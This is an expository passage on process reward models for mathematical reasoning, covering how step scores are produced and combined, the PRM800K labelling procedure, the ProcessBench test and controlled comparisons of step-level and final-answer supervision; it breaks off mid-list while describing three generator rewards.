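# Process reward models for mathematical reasoning and the role of base model capability

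## What a process reward model is and how it scores a solution

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to score each step of a worked solution, most often a solution to a mathematics problem written by another language model. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution one score. It is trained on labels for whether whole solutions are correct, which usually just means whether the final answer matches a known one. Training on step labels is called process supervision, and training on labels for whole solutions or final answers is called outcome supervision. Developers use both kinds of reward model to choose among several sampled solutions and to supply the reward when they train the solution-writing model by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well.

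Step scores are meant to provide information that a final answer lacks. A wrong answer does not show where the reasoning failed, and a right one can follow bad reasoning. It is less clear how much the extra detail helps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision at DeepMind on grade-school word problems and found similar rates of wrong final answers. About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clear advantage for step labels at OpenAI. They had a more capable model, far more human labelling and harder problems, so both results can be right, but it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The value of step labels may depend on how capable the models are.

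Capability here means how often a model solves problems of a given kind. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of a model's sampled solutions that reach the correct final answer.

### A solution with one wrong step

Work on PRMs starts from a base model, a language model that has been pretrained on a large body of text but not trained further. Developers train it further to make a generator, the model that writes the solutions (papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy). They also make the reward model by further training, sometimes from the same base model. A step is a unit of the written solution, usually a line or a paragraph, that receives its own score.

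Lightman and colleagues illustrate their labelling screen with a short algebra problem. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14. The solution below gets it wrong, and its scores are invented to show what a good PRM might give.

| Step | Text of the solution | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x. | 0.99 |
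| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | 0.98 |
| 3 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | 0.98 |
| 4 | Cross-multiplying, 5x = 2(3x − 7). | 0.97 |
| **5 (first error)** | **So 5x = 6x − 7.** | **0.08** |
| 6 | So x = 7. | 0.05 |

Step 5 should read 5x = 6x − 14, because the 2 multiplies the 7 as well. Step 6 is also wrong, even though it follows validly from step 5. A good ORM would give the whole solution a low score, say 0.05, but wouldn't show which step introduced the error.

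The PRM produces all six scores in one pass. The developers put a marker or a line break after each step, and the model processes the problem and the solution from left to right, producing a score at each marker. It computes each score only from the text that comes before it, so the error in step 5 does not affect the score of step 4. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the score after step t as r_t = σ(f(x, s_1 … s_t)), where x is the problem, s_1 to s_t are the steps so far, f is the trained model and σ maps its output into the range from 0 to 1.

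Implementations differ in how they compute the score. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of the word "Yes" against the word "No" at each marker. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small classifier to the language model. The classifier outputs the probability that the solution so far contains an error, which gives the same information on a reversed scale. Generative PRMs write a critique of the step before scoring it, which gives the model some room to work through the mathematics but requires generating a lot more text.

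An ORM can have almost the same internal structure as a process reward model, and the two differ mostly in their training labels. The ORM that Lightman and colleagues trained predicts at every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the whole solution is correct. At test time, they use only the prediction at the final token.

### From step scores to one score

To compare two solutions, we need to combine each one's step scores into a single number. The common rules are to multiply the scores, take the lowest, or take the last. These rules rank the following two solutions differently.

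| Solution | Steps | Score of every step | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 10 | 0.97 | 0.737 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Shorter | 4 | 0.93 | 0.748 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The shorter solution scores slightly higher under the product rule, but the longer one scores higher under the other two rules and under the geometric mean, which corrects the product for the number of steps.

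Multiplying the step scores is justified when the labels fit that use. Lightman and colleagues labelled each solution only up to its first wrong step, so their PRM in effect learned the probability that a step is correct given that every earlier step was correct. The product of these probabilities is the probability that every step is correct. The longer solution then deserves its lower score, because ten steps that each carry an independent 3% risk of error have a 26% chance of containing at least one error. But the product is misleading if the 0.97s don't reflect the real risk of error. A PRM that never scores a step above 0.97, even one that restates the question, will penalize a careful solution for writing out more steps.

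Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured how much this matters. In pools of 32 sampled solutions, Zheng deleted one step from one solution, scored the shortened copy with the reward model, and replaced another candidate with it. Across seven scoring models and two problem sets, the swap changed the selected solution an average of 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. For a recent PRM from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, the gap was only one or two points, which could be chance.

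The choice of rule often has little effect on final-answer accuracy, even when the rules favor different reasoning. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, though they note that the product is slightly biased against long solutions. Zheng found that for the Qwen model, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions on 216 of 500 competition problems, but their totals were similar, with 372 and 369 of the 500 right. On 149 of those 216 problems, both selected solutions had the right answer.

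The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. The last-step rule, which uses only the final step's score, makes sense if each score already covers the whole solution up to that point. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that it clearly beat the product and the minimum for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, which record how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. The product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on labels from humans or from a language model that checks each step.

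### Two ways of grading a PRM

Suppose a generator writes eight solutions to the fraction problem. Four end in 7, three in 14 and one in 2. Majority voting uses no reward model. It returns the most common final answer, which here is 7. Best-of-N samples N solutions and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With N = 8 and a PRM that catches the bracket error, it returns one of the solutions ending in 14. A hybrid method adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total, so three high-scoring solutions ending in 14 can beat four low-scoring ones ending in 7. Uesato and colleagues found that the hybrid improved on best-of-N by about a percentage point, whereas Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain.

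Best-of-N accuracy, the older way to grade a PRM, is the share of problems on which the solution it selects from N samples has the right final answer. It is easy to measure and reflects something people want, but it depends partly on the generator. If all N solutions to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every PRM gets the same score on that problem. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics. The highest score a PRM could get was therefore pass@8, the share of problems on which at least one of the eight solutions is right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, majority voting scored 96.7% and pass@8 was 98.1%, so a perfect selector could have improved on majority voting by only 1.4 points. On the much harder OlympiadBench, the figures were 44.4% and 59.6%, a gap of 15.2 points.

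Best-of-N also checks only final answers. A solution to the fraction problem might reach 5x = 6x − 14, continue with −x = 14, and then drop the minus sign to get x = 14. This is a trace error, meaning that the final answer is correct but at least one step is wrong. A PRM gets full credit for scoring this solution highly and may lose a point for marking it down because of the bad algebra. Such solutions are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions with correct final answers. The experts found errors in 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

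ProcessBench is an alternative test that doesn't depend on the final answer. It consists of 3,400 solutions, written by twelve generators, to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. For each solution, a model must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. In the first table's solution, the first wrong step is step 5, so answering step 4 or step 6 counts as a failure. A PRM only produces scores, so the tester sets a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it as the PRM's prediction.

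The test is to find only the first error because it is unclear whether later steps count as errors. The step "x = 7", for example, is false but follows from the line above. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention, defining the probability that the first error is at step j as the product of the scores before j, times one minus the score at j. For the invented scores above, the probability that the first error is at step 5 is 85%.

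Zheng and colleagues compute two accuracies, one on the flawed solutions and one on the correct ones, and combine them as a harmonic mean, which they call F1:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed × accuracy on correct) / (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on correct)

A 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues released scored 72.0 on the flawed GSM8K solutions and 96.4 on the correct ones. Its F1 is 82.4, close to the ordinary average of 84.2. The two measures differ much more when a model does well on only one kind of solution. Another PRM in their comparison, trained on the Monte Carlo labels of the Math-Shepherd dataset, accepted nearly every solution, scoring 4.0 on flawed Omni-MATH solutions and 95.0 on correct ones. Its ordinary average is 49.5, but its F1 is 7.7.

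### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

"Probability of correctness" has had two meanings in this literature, and Gadetsky and colleagues point out that both kinds of model are called PRMs. The score after a step can be the probability that the reasoning so far contains no mistake, or the probability that the finished solution will reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning researchers call a model that estimates future success a value model. Zhang and colleagues want to keep that name for it and reserve "PRM" for models that check the current step, whereas Li and colleagues define the quality of a step as the chance of eventual success.

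A model trained on outcome labels learns to estimate the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer, even if nobody intends it to. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) give a short proof in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. Suppose 100 solutions in the training set begin with the same lines, and 30 of them end in the right answer. Each solution is labelled 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for those opening lines that minimizes the total squared error against the labels is their average, 0.30, which is the observed success rate from that opening. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage when the model guides a search through unfinished solutions, because the chance of reaching the right answer then matters more than whether the steps so far are free of mistakes.

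A step's correctness doesn't always match the generator's chance of reaching the right answer from it. Step 5 above, 5x = 6x − 7, is wrong, but a generator that checks its work will substitute x = 7 into the fraction, get 7/14 instead of 2/5, and look for the mistake. Its chance of success after the wrong step might be 60%. Step 4 is correct, but a weak generator that gets the brackets wrong half the time has only about a 50% chance of success from there. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats both cases as label noise, with a false positive when the model recovers from a wrong step and a false negative when it fails after a correct one.

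The equation 5x = 6x − 7 either follows from the line before or doesn't, regardless of the model, but the chance of recovering from it depends on which model continues the solution. The scores of a PRM trained on future success therefore depend on that model's ability.

Human labels can also combine judgments about whether a step is correct with judgments about what can follow it. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to mark a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. The second condition depends on whether success is still possible from that step, not on how likely a given model is to succeed.

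### Where capability enters

Capability enters at three places: the generator, the model that the PRM is built on, and whoever or whatever labels the steps.

The generator's pass rate determines how many correct solutions are available to find, as the gap between GSM8K and OlympiadBench showed. The generator's ability presumably also affects which kinds of mistakes the PRM has to catch, and a misplaced bracket is easier to spot than an unjustified claim in an olympiad proof.

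A PRM's base model must be good enough at mathematics for the PRM to detect errors in a solution. Zhang and colleagues used the same method to train PRMs from a 7-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter model. The smaller PRM had an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the larger had 78.3.

Labels can come from a person or a model, and the problems can be too hard for either. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training, but they hesitated over competition problems until Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Even then, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions being labeled, mostly because too few annotators agreed. A completion model labels a partial solution by finishing it many times and using its success rate as the label, so the model's strengths and weaknesses affect the training data.

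The model that writes the solutions and the model that scores them are hard to vary separately. Uesato and colleagues built their generators and reward models from a single 70-billion-parameter base model, and Lightman and colleagues built all their large-scale models from GPT-4. Moving from one study to the other therefore changes both models at once.

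## Training the generator and the reward model from one large base model

Much of the later work on PRMs follows the procedure that Lightman and colleagues used at OpenAI in 2023. They made the generator and the reward models from GPT-4, paid people to label about 800,000 steps, and released the labels as the PRM800K dataset. Researchers still train on it, though usually with much smaller models.

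### From GPT-4 to a fixed generator

Lightman and colleagues started with the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token, without the reinforcement learning from human feedback that helps turn a base model into a chat assistant. Its training data probably included competition mathematics. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI mixed some of the training problems from GSM8K and MATH into GPT-4's training, as a tiny fraction of the total. Lightman and colleagues took both their training problems and their main test problems from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems.

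The team then trained the model further with two passes through MathMix, a collection of about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text that includes problems with solutions, discussions of mathematics and some synthetic data. The largest component is about 500 million tokens of "critiques grading data", none of which had been in GPT-4's pretraining. The name suggests text that assesses solutions, which would be good preparation for a reward model. The team left this component out when they trained their smaller models, so the large and small models differ in training data as well as size.

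The generator also had to write solutions that a program could split into steps. The team showed the model a few examples of solutions with one step per line and had it solve MATH training problems in that style. They discarded the solutions with wrong final answers and fine-tuned the model on the rest for one pass through the data. They intended the fine-tuning only to teach the model the format, not mathematics.

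Such fine-tuning is best kept short, because long training can reduce the variety of the generator's solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a 6-billion-parameter generator for 100 epochs on grade-school problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell, because the model had become overconfident and its solutions less varied. This hurts best-of-N, since a reward model can't select a correct solution that the generator never writes.

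The generator stayed fixed after its one epoch of training. It produced both the solutions that people labelled and those that the large reward models ranked at test time.

### What the labellers marked

Labellers saw a problem, its final answer and a solution from the generator, and marked each step of the solution as positive, neutral or negative. They did not see a reference solution, because the team didn't want to bias them toward one method.

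The labelling appendix defines a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and makes progress toward the solution. Everything else is negative. In the fraction problem, "call the numerator x" would be positive, a line that restates the question would be neutral, and 5x = 6x − 7 would be negative. A correct step can be negative if it is hard to verify or unreasonable to try, so the labels measure slightly more than correctness.

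The paper's main text describes neutral differently, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading statement or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The two descriptions don't fully agree, so anyone who uses the data has to decide how to treat neutral steps. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), which trains a PRM on PRM800K, counts them as free of errors. Lightman and colleagues put off the decision until test time, when they tried counting neutral steps as correct and as incorrect.

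"Let's Verify Step by Step" uses labels only up to the first negative step, mainly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. If a solution is correct, step labels carry the same information as a label for the whole solution. If it is wrong, they add only the location of the first mistake. Marking that location takes labellers little extra work, because they must look for the first mistake anyway when they judge a solution without an answer key.

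Uesato and colleagues had also asked their annotators for the first major mistake, but they then labelled every later step as incorrect. Their PRM therefore learned to predict whether all the steps so far are correct, not just the latest one. In the fraction problem, their rule makes the step "x = 7" a negative example, while the OpenAI rule excludes it from the training data.

To qualify for the main phase, labellers had to answer 30 screening questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. This fairly lenient standard may reflect how often reasonable people disagree about these steps. The team also mixed 10 to 20 control problems into each later round and removed labellers whose labelling quality dropped too far.

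The labelling had two phases. In phase 1, labellers rated several alternative versions of each step, and the solution continued from one they had rated positive, if there was one. If every version was negative, they could write their own. This was slow because labellers spent a lot of time on solutions that got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress. Phase 1 produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total. In phase 2, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance and the task ended at the first negative step.

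The raw dataset has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing the quality-control labels and the steps that labellers couldn't finish, the team had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly eleven labels per solution and six solutions per problem.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set, which brought it to 12,000 problems and left 500 for testing. The researchers were starting to collect several solutions to the same problems and worried about overfitting. The move makes extra work for later researchers. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), for example, had to remove the MATH test problems from PRM800K before evaluating on ProcessBench, which includes solutions to problems from the same test set.

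### Choosing convincing wrong answers

Human labels were expensive, so Lightman and colleagues did not want to collect them for solutions with obvious mistakes. In phase 2 they looked for "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. For each problem they sampled N solutions, removed those with the right answer, ranked the rest by PRM score and sent the top K to labellers. They also tried taking the top K across the whole dataset, so that some problems contributed more solutions than others.

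Suppose an early PRM has not yet learned to detect the bracket error in the fraction problem and gives three solutions these hypothetical scores.

| Final answer | What happens in the solution | PRM score | Sent to labellers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Every step is correct | 0.90 | No, the answer is right |
| 7 | The 2 does not multiply the 7 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 2 | The solution guesses a number | 0.03 | No, the PRM already rejects it |

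The solution ending in 7 is the most useful one to label. Its final answer is wrong, so it must contain a mistake, and its high score means that the PRM missed it. The labeller marks where it is. Such mistakes also matter most in best-of-N selection, where a wrong solution affects the result only if it scores higher than every correct one.

Phase 2 repeated this process over ten rounds, which the team called generations. Between rounds, they retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far and used it to choose the next solutions.

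The selection rule changed the data a great deal. The share of labelled solutions that ended correctly fell from 85.1% in phase 1, where labellers presumably kept steering solutions back on course, to 13.2% in phase 2. The team had added some of the correct phase 2 solutions on purpose, and others were included because the automatic grader had wrongly rejected their answers. Even so, 74.1% of the labelled steps in phase 2 were correct, because a wrong solution usually has several good steps before its first bad one. A PRM can therefore be trained on mostly failed solutions and still be trained on mostly positive labels.

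Because the rule throws out solutions with right answers, phase 2 should contain few trace errors. It is unclear how much this matters. A dropped minus sign looks much the same whether or not a later mistake cancels it, so a PRM could learn to catch it from wrong-answer solutions.

The team could not afford to repeat the human labelling with a different selection rule, so they tested the rule on smaller models, using the large PRM to provide labels in place of people. They estimated that the rule made the labels 2.6 times as efficient. The evidence for repeated retraining is weaker. When they tried retraining the selecting model between rounds at small scale, the process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. Ten generations of retraining may have helped the large PRM, but no experiment in the paper shows this.

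*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule. The method attaches several small classifiers to one language model and requests labels for a solution when the classifiers' predictions for a step are uncertain or differ. With 100,000 solutions available, the resulting PRM used half the labels and matched the ProcessBench score of one trained on all of them. The rule doesn't need the final answer, so it can be used on problems with no answer key. But it skips wrong solutions that all the classifiers accept with high confidence, which the OpenAI rule was designed to find.

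### Training the two reward models

Lightman and colleagues trained the PRM from the GPT-4 model that had been through MathMix. After the last token of each step, the model predicts one more token, which stands for the label. Training maximizes the log-likelihood of the correct label tokens:

L = log p(c_1 | x, s_1) + log p(c_2 | x, s_1, s_2) + … + log p(c_k | x, s_1 … s_k)

Here x is the problem, s_t is step t, c_t is its label, and k is the first negative step, or the last step if none is negative. The model already predicts tokens, so this needs no new output layer or special training code.

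For the wrong solution to the fraction problem, the labels are four positives and a negative, and step 6 is left out. A good PRM might give the correct labels probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.92, making L −0.16. A PRM that misses the bracket error might give the negative label a probability of only 0.10. L would then be −2.38, with −2.30 of it from step 5. Training therefore acts mostly on the step that the PRM got wrong, which is why convincing wrong answers are useful training examples.

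If neutral labels count as positive, this is the same as training the PRM to find the first error, which is how Gadetsky and colleagues write the standard PRM objective.

Lightman and colleagues needed a low learning rate to keep training stable, because switching a language model from predicting text to classifying steps is a big change. They trained each PRM for two epochs. The second epoch helped when the dataset was small and mattered less as it grew, but they kept it for consistency. Uesato and colleagues, who had only 1,560 labelled solutions, started their PRM from their trained ORM and cut the learning rate to a twentieth of their ordinary fine-tuning rate.

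The large ORM differed from the PRM in its data as well as its labels.

| | PRM | ORM |
|---|---|---|
| Training solutions | About 75,000, mostly convincing wrong answers | 100 per problem, sampled uniformly |
| Source of labels | People | Automatic check of the final answer |
| Training target | A label after each step, up to the first error | The same label at every token of the solution |
| Epochs | 2 | 1 |
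| Score for a solution | Product of the step scores | Prediction at the final token |

If the ORM's data covered the same 12,000 problems, it contained about 1.2 million solutions, 16 times as many as the PRM's. The team gave the ORM separate data because PRM800K contains so many wrong answers that an ORM trained on it alone would learn from a badly skewed sample. They also tried adding uniformly sampled solutions to the PRM800K ones, but this did not improve the ORM. Because the team gave each model the best data it could, the ORM is a strong baseline, but the training sets differ too much for a well-controlled comparison.

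In the fraction problem, the ORM's target is "incorrect" at every token of the wrong solution, including the harmless opening "call the numerator x". The ORM can learn that this opening is not the error only from other solutions that start the same way and succeed. Lightman and colleagues think this difficulty is the main reason step labels help. Most solutions to a hard problem go wrong somewhere, so labeling another one incorrect adds little information.

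The ORM recipe comes from Cobbe and colleagues, who called their model a verifier. They found that a verifier trained to predict at every token learned more slowly than one trained to predict only at the end, but it gave better results and was less prone to overfitting. They also kept training the verifier on ordinary text prediction, which helped in their tests, but Lightman and colleagues left this out.

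At test time, Lightman and colleagues also had to decide how to treat neutral steps. The PRM scored 78.2% with the product rule and 77.6% with the minimum when neutral steps counted as positive, and 77.4% and 77.8% when they counted as negative. The best and worst scores differ by 0.8 points, or four problems, much less than the reported 5.8-point gap between the PRM and the ORM. The main results use the best of the four rules. If the team chose it by looking at these test scores, that could have helped the PRM slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap.

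### Retraining the PRM while the generator stays fixed

The PRM was updated after every round of labelling, but the generator was never trained on the PRM's scores. Those scores were used only to choose which solutions people labelled and, at test time, which solution to return.

OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), blurs the distinction between the generator and the reward model by describing the result as coming from a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". It also lists as a benefit that process supervision trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. That could be true of a generator trained on step rewards, but the accompanying paper did not train one. It deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning of the generator, which it calls a natural next step.

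Keeping the generator fixed made the PRM's task easier. The PRM was trained on solutions from the same model whose solutions it would later score, so the types of mistake that labellers found in one round were still relevant in the next. A generator trained on the PRM's scores would change, tending to produce more of whatever the PRM overrates. Later experiments update the reward model while the generator is being trained, partly to deal with this problem.

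The team sampled 1,860 solutions to each test problem and chose the top-scoring one, which still gave the PRM many chances to score a wrong solution too highly. Cobbe and colleagues saw this happen with their 6-billion-parameter verifier, whose accuracy improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined. The OpenAI PRM kept its lead over the ORM as the number of samples grew, so the labelling had apparently covered many of the mistakes that this generator makes. This result doesn't show how the PRM would do with a generator that makes different mistakes.

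### What the base model contributes

A capable base model helped at nearly every stage. For example, the format training needed correct solutions that the model itself had written after seeing a few examples. A much weaker model would have produced fewer of these solutions, mostly for easy problems.

The usefulness of the selection rule also depends on the generator's ability. There are few convincing mistakes to find when the generator gets almost everything wrong in obvious ways, and few wrong answers to label when it gets almost everything right. The rule is probably most useful between these extremes, where GPT-4 was on MATH in 2023. Current models solve nearly all MATH problems, so repeating the procedure today would require harder ones.

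The PRM also drew on its base model's mathematical ability. GPT-4 could probably already recognize many of the mistakes, and the 800,000 labels probably trained it in what to look for and how to report it. The labels seem too few to teach a model trigonometry or modular arithmetic from scratch.

The generator's ability also matters at test time. In one example from the paper, the task is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the generator gets right in about 0.1% of attempts. We would expect about two correct solutions in 1,860 samples, and the PRM ranked a correct one first. The authors picked this example by hand, but they say that the PRM regularly finds correct solutions to problems with pass rates in the low single digits. For this to work, the generator must occasionally find the solution and the PRM must recognize it among more than a thousand failures.

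The paper doesn't show which of these contributions matters most. Its small-scale experiments used base models with about 200 times less pretraining compute, but they made the generator and the reward model smaller at the same time. They also took their step labels from the large PRM, so the results still depended partly on GPT-4's ability.

Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately, using outcome labels on grade-school math problems. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggested that the verifier often relied on rough cues rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly. If so, their result may not hold for a PRM on competition problems, where rough cues are less likely to be enough.

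### What newer open PRMs keep and change

Newer PRMs with public weights have mostly kept the step-by-step labels and the practice of ignoring everything after the first error. The biggest change is the starting model. Zhang and colleagues began with the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to solve mathematics problems and follow instructions. Duan and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version. Because this model already has the kind of mathematical training that GPT-4 got from MathMix, research groups don't have to assemble their own mathematical training text.

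Many groups also replace the layer that predicts the next token with a scalar head, a small new layer that outputs a score. Zhang and colleagues used two linear layers, and Jia and colleagues used a similar two-layer network with random starting weights. When the labels are "correct" and "incorrect", the training objective is still essentially the one above.

Others keep the original output layer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* trains its PRM to predict a positive or negative label token after each step. Its rationale is that this stays closer to what the model learned in pretraining and is less likely to damage its understanding of language. That is plausible, but Lightman and colleagues also used label tokens and still found the shift from pretraining large enough to need a low learning rate.

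Later work also keeps the formatting stage, which sometimes does more than fix the format. *ScalePRM* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator on solutions with a tag around each step. A 72-billion-parameter model had written those solutions, so the smaller model probably learned some mathematics from them as well. This makes it harder to tell how capable the generator was before the PRM was used.

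A PRM seems to need a reasonably capable starting model, with smaller gains beyond that point, at least on the problems tested in two 2025 papers. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained PRMs from seven Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and used them to select solutions from the same generator. Accuracy rose quickly with size at first and then more slowly. *GenPRM* (2025) found a similar pattern with generative PRMs. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised F1 from 57.3 to 75.2, but going to 32 billion added little.

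Researchers now usually pair PRM800K with generators other than the one that wrote its solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on this dataset and used it to choose among eight solutions from a Qwen generator. The PRM averaged 64.9% across seven problem sets, slightly below majority voting at 66.2%, whereas the original PRM had clearly beaten majority voting. The mismatch between the labelled solutions and the new generator may partly explain this difference. But the newer PRM also had a much smaller base model and far fewer solutions to choose from, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

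## Controlled comparisons of step labels and final-answer labels

A fair test of step labels would compare two reward models trained from the same base model on the same solutions, with only the labels differing. Repeating it with weaker and stronger base models would show whether capability matters. The DeepMind and OpenAI studies each did part of this and reached different results. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of step labelling rather than to their more capable base model. Their evidence makes that plausible but does not rule out capability as an explanation.

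### A small difference on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, with 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter base model on the dataset's human-written solutions and sampled 96 solutions to each test problem. Their ORM was trained on 96 sampled solutions per training problem, or about 680,000 in total if every problem was included. Their PRM was trained on 1,560 annotated solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. Because the annotation budget was small, they used only problems on which majority voting had failed.

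The team used each reward model to choose answers by the hybrid method of adding up scores. People then checked the steps of the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer. The table gives trace error as a share of the solutions with correct answers.

| Training of the generator | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
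| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Rewarding right final answers only | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Rewarding right final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The PRM's lead over the ORM in final answers is 0.7 percentage points, or about nine test problems. Its lead in trace error is even less certain. Annotators checked 200 solutions with correct final answers per system, so the trace error rates of 3.5% for the PRM and 4.4% for the ORM correspond to about seven and nine flawed solutions. The annotators also disagreed a lot. If both must object to a solution for it to count as flawed, the rates are 0.5% for the PRM and 0.6% for the ORM. If one objection is enough, they are 6.5% and 8.3%.

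Some of the flagged errors were trivial. In one example, the model correctly works out that a man uses six face masks a day and then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". One of five randomly chosen trace errors in the paper's appendix is just a blank line, and the authors say they would have accepted that solution.

The generator's training affected the reasoning more. The generator in the table's last two rows started from the base model with five worked examples in its prompt. The team then fine-tuned it on its own solutions that reached the right answer, so it never saw human reasoning apart from the five examples. It got nearly as many final answers right as the generator that imitated human solutions, but its trace error was much higher, and choosing solutions with an ORM didn't eliminate that difference.

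In the reward-model comparison, the PRM started from the trained ORM, so the experiment measures what a small number of step labels add to a large number of outcome labels. The step labels added little, and the experiment can't show how well a PRM would do with step labels alone.

Neither reward model helped much on unfamiliar problems. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, majority voting had an error rate of 67.6%, compared with 65.4% with the ORM and 67.7% with the PRM.

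### Why the ORM learned to check steps

The ORM did well partly because it had learned something close to step checking. Uesato and colleagues compared its predictions with step labels and outcome labels on 913 steps that people had annotated. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels, which it was trained to predict, 77% of the time.

Part of this gap would appear with any good ORM. In the wrong solution to the fraction problem, the opening "call the numerator x" has the outcome label "incorrect" but the step label "correct". The bracket error comes later, so an ORM that scores only the opening will predict "correct" if most solutions that start this way succeed. That prediction matches the step label rather than the outcome label, even though ORMs are trained on outcome labels.

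That can't be the whole explanation, because the ORM also agreed more with the step labels on the last step alone. On that step, the two kinds of label differ only when the final answer is right and some earlier step is wrong. The ORM was therefore giving lower scores to some right answers with bad reasoning, even though its training labels treated them as correct. The paper suggests that recognizing a sound step may be easier for the model than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given. The fall in trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% supports this, since trace error counts only solutions with right answers.

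They also warn that the effect may be specific to this kind of problem. On GSM8K, wrong reasoning rarely reaches the right answer, so outcome labels are nearly as good as labels for whether the whole solution is sound. On olympiad-level problems, the ProcessBench experts found errors in about half of the right-answer solutions they checked, so an ORM would receive many positive labels for bad reasoning.

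Later work has found the same tendency in newer models. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the intermediate steps of some solutions with steps from other solutions and left the final step unchanged. Their ORMs became much worse at judging the final answer, so they had been relying on more than the answer itself. The drop was larger for 7-billion-parameter ORMs than for 1.5-billion-parameter ones, which suggests that the more capable model relied more on the reasoning.

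In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this tendency. Their model writes out its checks, judges each step and then judges the whole solution. Only the final verdict earns a reward, but accurate step checks make that verdict more likely to be right, so training reinforces them too. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels and no step labels did well on ProcessBench, which tests step-level checking. This presumably works only if the starting model can already check some steps correctly, because otherwise the reward has nothing to reinforce. If so, a more capable base model might need fewer step labels.

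### Three rewards for the generator

Uesato and colleagues also trained generators with three different rewards. They used expert iteration, which alternates between searching for good solutions with the current generator and fine-tuning the generator on what the search finds. Starting from the generator that imitated human solutions, they compared three ways of searching:

- **Final-answer reward:** sample 96 solutions to a problem and keep a random one with the right answer.
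- **ORM reward:** sample 96 solutions and keep the one that the ORM scores highest.
- **PRM reward:** sample 96 candidates for the next step, keep the one that the PRM scores highest, and continue from there until the solution is finished.

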